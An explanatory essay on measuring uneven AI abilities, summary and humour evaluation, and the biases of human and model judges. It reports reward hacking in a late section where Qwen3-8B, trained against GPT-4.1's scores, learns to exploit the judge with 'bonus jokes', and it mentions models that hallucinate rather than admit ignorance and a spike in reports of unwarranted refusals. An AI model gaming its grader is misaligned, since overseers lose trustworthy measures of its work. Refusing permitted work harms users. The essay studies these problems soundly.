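Morris and colleagues propose a way to put a number on it. For each task $i$, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. They cut it off at a limit $C$, such as 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't swamp everything else:

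$$z'_i = \max\left(-C, \min\left(C, \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The list of these values is the *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index* $J$ is their spread around their own average $\bar{z}'$:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar{z}')^2}$$

The index measures only how much a model's performance relative to people varies across tasks. It is zero for a model that is one standard deviation better than people at everything, and also for one that is one standard deviation worse at everything.

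Their worked example has two tasks, the mathematics contest AIME and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Maths | Visual puzzles | Average | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the newer model is more capable and smoother. Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and working through it reveals two problems.

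One limitation is that the benchmarks have maximum scores. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 out of 15 on AIME, so its maths value could hardly rise further, and any improvement on the puzzles would make its profile look smoother. A model with perfect scores on both tests would get 2.50 for maths and 1.57 for the puzzles, giving it an index of 0.47 however good it really was at either.

The two human averages also come from different kinds of people. The maths average is for contestants, who are far better at maths than most adults. If the comparison were with ordinary adults and Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths value reached the limit of 3, its index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 with no change in the model.

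### Whether the unevenness will last

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in an October 2025 talk that AI may stay jagged for a long time. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives four reasons:

- **Checking.** Developers can train a model intensively on maths and code because a program can tell whether the answer is right. Nobody has a quick way to score a business strategy, or a plan for which summer camps a child should go to.
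- **Context.** A software project is already text, so a model can read it. Managing grants at a university means working with awkward websites and out-of-date guidance, and knowing whom to ask for an exception.
- **Opponents.** A research team wants its AI to succeed. In military work, or on the open web, other people are trying to make it fail.
- **Physical work.** Some jobs that look purely mental go better with a body. An event planner walks round the venue, and some laboratory research depends on years of hands-on tinkering.

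Toner's claim is about the order in which AI gains abilities and the gaps between them, and Toner considers it compatible with AI eventually beating people at everything. People who disagree often expect AI to take over AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but accept that it may be specific to this stage of development.

Individual weaknesses can disappear quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. Within months, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, using software from OpenAI that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

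This is only weak evidence against Toner, though. ARC-AGI-3 has clear rules and automatic scoring, so we would expect rapid progress on it given Toner's first reason. Progress on business strategy or grant management would be a better test, but it is also the hardest to measure.

GPT-6 Astra's abilities are still uneven. OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult maths problems, and that it has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Its chess rating converts to roughly 1,760 on the world chess federation's scale, better than an average club player but more than 400 points short of a master. It also often gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

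Slightly older models were also weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times each and encouraged them to take notes. The models barely improved and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Their successors may do better.

### Jagged compared with what?

When we call AI jagged, we treat human ability as the smooth standard. Morris and colleagues admit that the concept is "inherently anthropocentric". Under their definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as perfectly smooth. If a pocket calculator were the standard, people would look very jagged, since they can tell jokes but struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers.

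People's skills can be uneven even within chess. Five players each tried 20 positions from Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025). A player rated 2,035 solved 75%, as did a player rated 2,400, while a player rated 2,265 solved only half. Twenty puzzles is a small sample, so some of this unevenness may be luck.

I think the objection is right about the jaggedness index, which depends on which people the model is compared with as well as on the model. It also undermines the idea that AI will naturally become smoother as it improves. A smooth profile is one shaped like the human profile, and there is no particular reason a system that learns differently would end up with that shape, even if it beats people at everything.

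But models A and B would still be hard to rank, and OpenAI's chess ratings would still have fallen, if people compared AI with something other than humans or used no reference at all.

There are also practical reasons to compare AI with people. Employers have built jobs around combinations of skills that people tend to have, so a model that lacks one of them may be unable to do the whole job. Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems are therefore more likely to assist workers, while smoother ones could replace them quite suddenly once they are cheap enough. Users also judge AI by human patterns. Someone who can solve research-level maths problems will usually admit when they don't know something, and a user who expects the same of GPT-6 Astra will sometimes be misled.

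## Scoring summaries and jokes

Unlike a chess game, a summary or joke has no result, so someone has to read it and judge how good it is. People often disagree about the same text.

Two people can score the same summary differently without either making a mistake. Suppose a newspaper reports on a trial of a new drug. A patient wants to know the side effects, while an investor wants to know when the drug might go on sale. A summary that covers only the side effects is good for the patient and poor for the investor. Even for the patient, two summaries with hardly a word in common could be equally good. Jokes have the same problem, and how funny a joke is also depends on what the listener has heard before.

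### Counting shared words

Researchers have often avoided asking readers by comparing a machine's summary with one from a person, called the *reference*. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced the best-known measures of this kind, which count the words that the two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In general, for runs of $N$ words:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{runs in the reference that also appear in the summary}}{\text{all runs in the reference}}$$

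ROUGE-L instead finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Suppose the reference is "The council voted to close the library on Sundays", and two systems produce these summaries:

- **False:** "The council voted not to close the library on Sundays."
- **Faithful:** "Councillors have decided that the library will shut every Sunday."

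| Measure | False summary | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| ROUGE-2 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 9/9 = 1.00 | 2/9 = 0.22 |

The false summary contains every word of the reference in the right order, and the extra "not" breaks up only one pair, "voted to". The faithful summary shares just "the" and "library". Software that ignores word endings would match "Sunday" with "Sundays", but that only raises the faithful summary's ROUGE-1 score to 3/9. Many researchers take account of how much of the summary appears in the reference, so that long summaries don't have an advantage. The false summary still scores much higher on ROUGE-1 this way, with 0.95 against 0.21 for the faithful one.

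This example is an extreme case, and researchers average ROUGE over hundreds of summaries. They knew small differences in score were unreliable, but they generally thought a gap of five points or more, on a scale of 0 to 100, reflected a real difference in what people preferred.

GPT-3, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI, broke that rule. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared it with two other systems, BRIO and T0. BRIO was trained specifically to summarise, using large collections of news articles with reference summaries. T0 was trained on many tasks, and its training data included some of the same collections. GPT-3 received only an article and an instruction to summarise it in one or three sentences.

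Goyal and colleagues collected 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC for the human comparison. They recruited 60 people for each set and showed every article to three of them, who picked the best and worst summaries. They calculated ROUGE on 500 older articles from each standard test set because the new articles had no reference summaries.

| System | Best by majority vote, CNN | Best by majority vote, BBC | ROUGE-L, CNN | ROUGE-L, BBC |
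|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 57% | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 28.5 | 35.8 |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries on both sets, but they had the lowest ROUGE-L scores on both. Their scores were even lower than those earlier researchers had reported for simply copying an article's first three sentences.

The likely reason is that BRIO and T0 had learned to imitate the references. The people who built the BBC collection removed each article's opening sentence and used it as the reference summary of the rest, though it hadn't been written as a summary. A high ROUGE score therefore partly measured how well a system had learned one publication's style. T0 outscored GPT-3 on the three collections that were in T0's training data and scored lower on the fourth, which wasn't.

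A chart of ROUGE scores would have shown GPT-3 as much worse at summarisation than earlier models, although readers thought it was much better.

However, the three readers unanimously chose GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of the articles. For more than 60%, at least one reader chose the system that came second overall. Goyal and colleagues concluded that there is no universal definition of a good summary. A majority vote shows which system most readers prefer, but not why, or whether a particular reader would agree.

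### Checking the facts

People are more likely to agree on whether a summary is faithful to its source, a narrower question than whether it is good. In the simplest check, a person or a program reads an article and a sentence from a summary, then judges, yes or no, whether the article supports the sentence. *Thomson* (2026) describes two sets of such questions, CoGenSumm with 400 items and XSumFaith with 1,250. XSumFaith's summaries reword their articles more heavily, so a program can't rely as much on spotting shared words.

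These question sets test the checker rather than the summariser, and a checker that works on one generation of summaries may fail on the next. Automatic checkers gave GPT-3 low accuracy scores on most of the datasets Goyal and colleagues used, even though the researchers rarely found factual errors when they read its summaries themselves. Developers had built and tested those checkers on older systems' mistakes.

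Length matters too, because a longer summary has more statements that could be wrong. *AraHalluEval* (2025), a study of models that write Arabic, accounts for this by dividing the number of errors by the number of factual statements. A summary with two errors in 20 statements (10%) therefore scores better than a summary with one error in four (25%). But the rate ignores omissions, so a summary with a single true but trivial statement would get a perfect score.

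Checkers also need a rule for statements that are true but don't come from the source. A journalist who summarises a scientific paper might add a correct explanation of a technical term. Checkers would reject that explanation if they compared it only with the paper, but accept it if they also used other sources.

The choice of scoring rule can change whether people or models score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used four automatic methods that split each summary into claims and look for evidence in outside sources. People's summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. But on news stories about scientific papers, people's summaries scored below the models' average when only the paper counted as evidence.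 Their scores recovered when outside knowledge also counted.

Liu and colleagues say this is because people more often add useful background, while models more often make things up. The outside check also has limits, because a web search may find little about some of the material they used, such as Chinese web novels and European Union law.

### Scoring against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of qualities that raters score separately. SummEval, for example, contains 1,600 summaries of the same 100 articles by 16 systems. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) explains that raters scored each summary from one to five for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. Separate scores make it easier to notice a summary that is well written but factually wrong.

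Liu and colleagues used a rubric to compare the same five models with people. For each of 1,820 items, three raters saw the source and six summaries in random order, without knowing who or what wrote each one. They rated each summary from one to five on four qualities and then ranked all six. The human summary ranked above each model's summary between 66% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the type of document.

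Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people on coherence.

Several earlier studies found that people prefer summaries by models to those by humans. Liu and colleagues suggest that an overall preference mixes up fluency with content, which favours fluent models. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and preferred the human ones. Their documents may have mattered, since they included long novels, laws and recorded talks as well as news.

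The choice of raters may have mattered as well. Liu and colleagues had experts with doctorates score some of the summaries, then accepted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose scores were similar to the experts'. This made the raters fairly consistent, but the results therefore reflect the experts' idea of a good summary. Goyal and colleagues deliberately gave their readers no definition of quality and asked what they would like to see when browsing the web. Both approaches are reasonable, but a model could improve by one standard without improving by the other.

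The models may have seen the human summaries during training, so Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without help from AI, with up to two hours for each. With the new summaries, people's lead over the models on informativeness and faithfulness grew for every type of document.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Liu and colleagues had all five models rate the summaries, but excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries. The model judges also preferred the human-written summaries, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. When most human raters preferred one of two summaries, a model judge agreed 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the judge and the quality being rated.

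These results are a snapshot of spring 2026, and newer models might do better.

### Recognising and explaining jokes

Because testers can prepare the right answers in advance, tests of humour often measure whether a model can recognise or explain a joke, which takes different skills from writing one.

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) introduced three tests based on the caption contest in *The New Yorker*. Each week, readers send in captions for a cartoon and the magazine's editors choose three finalists. The first test was to pick which of five captions belonged to a cartoon. The second was to say which of two captions for the same cartoon had done better, according to either the editors or a public vote. For comparison, three people answered a sample of the questions. They saw the cartoons, while the best models worked from written descriptions.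 Hessel and colleagues added GPT-4 to the comparison in 2023.

| Test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Match a caption to its cartoon | 84.5% (GPT-4) | 94.0% |
| Pick the public's favourite of two | 73.3% (GPT-4) | 83.7% |
| Pick the editors' finalist of two | 69.8% (GPT-3, trained on other contests) | 64.6% |

The last row doesn't show that the model had a better sense of humour than people. Another model, which saw only the captions and never the cartoons, scored 64.5%, almost the same as people who saw both. So some of what set the finalists apart must have been in their wording, and a model can learn the editors' habits from past contests. Hessel and colleagues warn against treating the editors' choices as the truth about what is funny.

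The third test was to explain why a caption was funny. Judges compared GPT-4's explanations with one researcher's, and preferred the researcher's in 68% of cases. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) describes *HumorBench*, which makes explanations easier to score by giving a model judge the key point of each joke. The judge passes an explanation only if it covers that point.

Early ChatGPT was much better at explaining jokes than at writing them. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked it for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time. They received 1,008 jokes, and more than 90% were repeats of the same 25 jokes. Four puns made up about half. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field."

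All 25 were existing jokes. ChatGPT gave a sound explanation for 23 of them, so by that measure it understood jokes well. However, it also confidently explained a line about a cookie going to the gym, even though the line had no discernible point.

Rating jokes one at a time would miss this repetition, because the scarecrow pun is good the first time. Counting repeats reveals it without any judgement of taste. But a model could reach a repetition rate of zero by writing a thousand different bad jokes.

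### Comparing models with human joke writers

Later studies reduced repetition by giving the writers something specific to joke about. *How funny is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and members of the public the same prompts, and asked people to rate the answers without knowing who wrote them. It also compared ChatGPT's satirical headlines with ones from *The Onion* in the same way. Raters found ChatGPT's jokes about as funny as the human ones, or funnier, even though the model was of the same generation as the one that kept telling the scarecrow joke.

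The outcome of such a contest depends a great deal on which people the model competes against. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, used *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players think of a funny answer to a prompt. They took 200 prompts from two websites where users vote on one another's answers. Four native speakers rated each answer from zero to four, and the averages for funniness were:

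| Answer | Funniness |
|---|---|
| Human answer with the most votes | 2.56 |
| Human answer with an average number of votes | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 |
| Human answer with the fewest votes | 1.23 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to be serious | 0.98 |
| Winning human answer to a different prompt | 0.68 |

The same table could support a headline that AI is funnier than people or a headline that says the opposite. The bottom two rows suggest that the raters were responding to the joke and its fit with the prompt, not just rewarding any well-written answer.

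*AI Humor Generation* (Kim and Chilton, 2025) compared AI captions for 20 images with strong human ones, the five most upvoted Instagram comments on each image. Another ten captions per image came from GPT-4o and HumorSkills, a system built mainly on GPT-4o. HumorSkills describes the image, looks for comic angles, writes 30 captions and picks the best five using a model trained on the tastes of Generation Z. Raters scored its captions only 0.08 points below the human ones on a five-point scale, and clearly above those from GPT-4o alone.

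Kim and Chilton describe HumorSkills as equal to the top comments in funniness because the difference wasn't statistically significant. The p-value was 0.053, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the evidence leans slightly towards the human captions being funnier. More importantly, a model's humour, like its chess, depends on how the model is set up. All the models in these studies have newer successors, so the results are better evidence about how to measure humour than about how funny current models are.

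### Ratings without an agreed winner

The MWAHAHA competition rated joke-writing systems with a method similar to chess's Elo ratings. People saw jokes from two systems and voted for the funnier one, and the organisers calculated the ratings from these votes. Entrants had to write jokes about recent headlines or jokes that used unusual pairs of words, so they couldn't reuse old jokes. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 37 teams entered. Most of the elaborate systems were barely better than the organisers' own entry, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt, which tied for first place in every category.

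The ratings don't show how these systems compare with human writers, because all the entrants were computer programs. They are also imprecise. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) reports that the team of that name had a top-ranked rating of 1,041 in English, with a 95% interval from 1,009 to 1,064. That interval is 55 points wide, and by the Elo formula, a system rated 55 points above another is expected to win 58% of the votes between them.

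Voters also often disagree about which joke is funnier. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on only 19 pairs (31.7%). If each had chosen by tossing a coin, all three would have agreed on about 15.

An average can be meaningful even when individuals disagree. If one system's jokes win 55% of votes in the long run, we can detect that preference by collecting enough votes. The uncertainty in a share of $n$ independent votes is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so distinguishing 55% from an even split takes around 400 votes. With 60 votes, the uncertainty is 13 percentage points. The result also depends on who votes, since a different audience could produce a different ranking from the same jokes.

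Model judges can supply thousands of votes cheaply, and they can be very consistent. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) had two model judges rank nine joke-writing models. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.889, so the judges disagreed about the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models.

But two judges can agree because they share the same bias. Sakabe and colleagues found that model judges gave the most weight to novelty, whereas people cared most about whether they could relate to the joke. This difference matters because an answer can be novel without being funny. Human raters considered the answers that belonged to a different prompt slightly more novel than average human answers, but by far the least funny of all. In *HumorGen*, a model judge matched the human consensus on 35 of 60 pairs (58.3%), which is within the range that guessing could produce and well below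 the agreement that Liu and colleagues found for summaries.

Most of these ratings also cover only the written joke. In *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), people listened to stand-up comedy performed by an AI. They liked jokes in which the AI made fun of being a machine, but a flat voice spoiled the effect. One listener thought it sounded like someone reading from a script.

### No metric, a poor proxy or a partial metric

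Each method answers a different question and leaves others open:

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Words shared with a reference | Truth, and good summaries in other words |
| Fact checks | Share of claims with support | Missing information and readability |
| Rubrics | Each listed quality, by the raters' standard | Anything not listed, and how much each quality matters |
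| Preference votes | Which text one audience likes more | The reasons, and other audiences |
| Caption and explanation tests | Understanding of existing jokes | Writing new ones |
| Repetition counts | Variety | Whether any of the jokes are funny |

For a forecaster, it matters whether a task has no metric, a poor proxy or a sound metric for only part of it.

Some tasks have no metric. For example, there is no agreed way to score how amusing a model is over a long conversation. A forecaster can still pose an answerable question about such a task by specifying the audience, the format and the human baseline in advance, though the judges' standards may change before the forecast is resolved.

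A **poor proxy** is a metric that can fall while quality rises, or rise while quality falls. ROUGE became one when general-purpose models stopped imitating the reference summaries. A poor proxy can be worse than no metric, because it still produces a tidy trend line, and readers can't tell from the chart that the line points the wrong way.

A sound metric for part of a task can support forecasts about that part. For example, a forecaster could reasonably predict when fewer than 1% of the claims in a model's news summaries will contradict the article, and a careful check could show whether the prediction was right. The check wouldn't measure whether the summaries included what readers needed to know.

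An error rate is a good measure of a summary's faithfulness but a risky measure of its overall quality, because a model can lower it by leaving out anything difficult. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness when they had the models check and revise their own drafts for 120 of the documents. People's summaries then beat the models' on faithfulness 64% of the time, down from 68%, but beat them on conciseness 56% of the time, up from 49%.

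## Why trends judged without a metric are unreliable

People judge whether AI is getting better at tasks that have no metric, such as being amusing over a long conversation, mostly by what they have seen. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that most people probably judge progress at hard-to-check work, such as coming up with research ideas, from using the models every day.

Any one of these judgements can be sound. An editor who knows a report well can tell when a summary has missed the point. But to say that summaries have improved since last year, the editor has to compare two judgements, and the comparison is only fair if both used the same standard. Suppose the rating someone gives at time $t$ depends on the quality of the work $Q_t$, the standard they hold it to $S_t$, and luck $e_t$:

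$$J_t = Q_t - S_t + e_t$$

The change in ratings between two dates is then

$$J_2 - J_1 = (Q_2 - Q_1) - (S_2 - S_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

A critic whose standards rise over time will understate progress. If quality and standards both rise by two points, the ratings stay flat and progress seems to have stopped. A critic who is equally harsh at both dates doesn't distort the trend, because the harshness lowers both ratings by the same amount.

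### How impressions drift

People can change their standards without intending to. In 2018 the psychologists David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked which were blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning them about the effect didn't stop it. Chatbot users plausibly make a similar shift, and start to count a dull or slightly evasive answer as a bad one once nonsense becomes rare.

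What people want from a model also changes. In November 2026, thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, despite its strong benchmark scores. Users felt that AI was intelligent enough and wanted it to be wiser. The complaint may be fair, but hardly anyone would have thought to make it about GPT-2.

The examples people remember are also a biased sample. People share the funniest joke a model has told or its stupidest mistake, and both become more extreme as more people use the model. If the quality of a model's jokes follows a bell curve, the best of 100 jokes will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A model that gains users will therefore seem to produce better jokes, and worse ones, even if it hasn't changed.

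Counts of complaints have the same weakness. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals in April 2026, more than in any earlier month. Claude Opus 4.7 came out that month and may well have refused too often, but the count would also rise if the tool had more users or if users had become more willing to complain.

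Even one person with fixed standards will ask for different things as models improve. Here is an invented example of a user who gives the model harder work once it can handle the easy work:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 95% | 98% |
| Success on hard requests | 40% | 60% |
| Share of requests that are hard | 10% | 60% |
| Success overall | 90% | 75% |

The model got better at both kinds of request, but the user's experience of it got worse.

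Finally, small steady gains are hard to notice. Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong and cuts that rate by a tenth every month. After a year it gets less than 3% wrong. But someone who asks 20 questions a month would see an average of two errors in the first month and 1.8 in the second, and luck alone often moves the count by one or two. That person will probably remember a single striking error, such as an invented court case, more easily than the gradual improvement.

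Rising standards and harder requests hide progress, while people sharing more highlights can exaggerate it. So there is no simple correction, such as assuming that progress is always a bit faster than it seems.

### Votes between chatbots

One way to deal with shifting standards is to have people compare two answers side by side. Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers mostly from the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023, does this on a large scale. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer or a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. The organisers fit ratings to the votes using the same formula as Elo ratings in chess.

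A voter with high standards applies them to both answers, so $S_t$ cancels. For comparing two models on the site at the same time, this works better than asking people for scores out of ten.

Ratings based on head-to-head votes work less well for models from different years, which voters may never compare directly. Suppose model B wins 60% of votes against A in 2024, and C wins 60% against B in 2025. Each result is worth about 70 points on the Elo scale, so the ratings put C 141 points above A and predict that it would win 69% of votes against A. That prediction depends on voters in both years wanting the same things. If people in 2024 mostly rewarded a friendly tone and people in 2025 mostly rewarded correct code, the two gaps measure different qualities, and their sum doesn't measure either one.

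The mix of prompts also matters, because easy prompts can't show which of two good models is better. If the better model wins 80% of votes on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones, then with equal numbers of each it wins 65% overall, a lead of 108 points. If visitors start sending hard prompts 80% of the time, its share rises to 74% and its lead to 182 points, even though neither model has changed.

The best-documented problem is that style sways votes. In August 2024 the Arena's organisers added the length and formatting of each answer to their statistical model to estimate these effects. Length mattered most. When one answer was longer by one standard deviation of their measure, its odds of winning rose by about 28%. This is equivalent to roughly 43 rating points, or 56% of the votes between two otherwise equal models. After the adjustment, some small models that wrote long, neatly formatted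 answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. However, longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of length from that of content.

Developers can also choose what to enter. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the site added it. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch. Picking the highest-rated of many variants inflates the rating through luck alone. If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

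When one model leads another on the site by 200 points in the same month, the votes are good evidence that visitors prefer its answers. They are much weaker evidence about the speed of progress when the top score rises by 200 points over two years, because the opponents, prompts, voters and styles have all changed in that time.

### Language models as judges

A model judge might avoid the problem of human judges getting bored or used to better answers. Its developer can also freeze it, so that the same judge scores answers from every year. On some tasks, model judges' verdicts match people's fairly well. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts' verdicts matched one another (81%). On jokes, however, a model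 judge may do little better than chance, as the *HumorGen* comparison showed.

Zheng and colleagues also measured several biases:

- **Order.** They showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers and then swapped the order. It gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and usually favoured the first answer when it didn't.
- **Padding.** They lengthened answers by rewording points already in them. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, against 9% for GPT-4.
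- **Its own answers.** GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and the early Claude about 25. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the data were too limited to be sure about the others.

A constant bias does limited harm to a trend unless the answers change in the way that triggers it, which often happens. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford, had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for more detail. If developers had simply made their models wordier each year, the benchmark would have shown rapid progress. A later version that adjusts for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

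Replacing the judge is worse, because it also changes the scores of old answers. Based on the padding results, a test full of padded answers would have produced very different scores depending on whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was the judge, though both models were available at the time.

Changing only the judge's instructions can shift the score. In the discussion of *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* (2025), a commenter asked Claude to rate a long joke about a cat and a laser pointer, and got 6 out of 10. When the commenter asked again, adding that there would be many jokes, some good and some bad, and that honesty was essential, the score fell to 3. Another reader got a 7, along with the criticism that the joke was disjointed.

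The usual remedy is to have the old and new judges score some of the same answers. Suppose three models are released a year apart, and the old judge gives the first 6.0 and the second 7.0. A stricter judge then gives the third 7.1, so progress seems to have almost stopped. But if the new judge also scores the second model and gives it 6.2, the latest gain is 0.9, nearly as large as the one before. This works if the new judge is stricter by the same amount about everything. If it is stricter only about padding, the correction depends on how much padding the shared answers contain.

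Freezing the judge model prevents scores from shifting because the judge changed, for as long as someone can still run that model. However, an old judge may not be able to recognise answers better than any it could have written, and developers have had longer to learn which answers it rates highly.

### Training a model to please a judge

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* shows what happens when a judge's score becomes the goal. The set-up used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them. The training method, GRPO, compares each joke's score $r_i$ with the average $\bar{r}$ of a group of attempts:

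$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the spread of scores in the group. The program makes jokes with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely, regardless of whether a person would laugh at them. If four jokes score 4, 5, 5 and 8, the average is 5.5, so the model moves towards whatever earned the 8.

In the first version of the reward, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from one to five, and Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. It stopped when a more detailed rubric gave points for originality. Scores then climbed steadily, and Qwen's jokes became absurd. Qwen also learned to add short "bonus jokes" at the end, including one about a tiny alien spaceship, and GPT-4.1 rewarded these.

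The author then asked for a score for humour alone, with originality as one consideration. Scores rose again, to a maximum of 9 out of 10, and two jokes tied for first. GPT-4.1 seemed to have an unusually strong bias towards jokes about the devil scamming people, so the author went back to an earlier stage and trained again. The cat joke eventually won, but the author didn't find it funny. It also featured wizardry, unionising mice, a "Realm of Snacks" and a LinkedIn message. When someone reversed the reward and trained Qwen to write the *least* funny joke, they preferred the result, in which a dog explains that it isn't a dog person.

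This was an informal experiment with a small model, and no panel of raters checked the author's opinion. Still, a chart of GPT-4.1's scores would have shown humour improving quickly in each round of training. The judge, its instructions and the task stayed the same within each round, so the drift described above did not cause this misleading trend. The model had learned to exploit differences between GPT-4.1's taste and people's. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it.

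Commenters suggested averaging three judges or having the judge rank jokes instead of scoring them. Both might help, though judges that share a weakness would still favor the same bad jokes. One commenter tried to write better instructions and found it surprisingly hard. GPT-4o and Claude rated a baffling machine-written joke about sourdough ancestry above the most popular joke on a Reddit forum, and Gemini rated it only slightly lower.

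The problem may also affect larger models. thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which isn't always what the user wanted. This impression comes from using the model and from other people's reactions, so it may be unreliable, but it fits what happened to Qwen.

### METR's hard-to-score tasks

Much of the evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from work a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may disagree about whether a finished piece of work is good, and that employers have the same trouble judging human workers.

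METR, the evaluation group behind the time horizon, has tried to measure some of this work anyway. For its *Research Update* (2025), researchers ran hidden tests on code written by AI agents, then read a random sample of the submissions and judged each as a whole. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues went further in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), using tasks that have no automatic test.

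One task was to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can clear the bar without being worth METR's time to use.

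These judges are about as well qualified as anyone could be, since they design evaluations professionally and would use the results. The task is also a recent addition, so they probably scored the older models' designs recently, by much the same standard. That makes the improvement believable. But the labels are ordinal, and two of them can't be used to predict when a model will be clearly above the bar.

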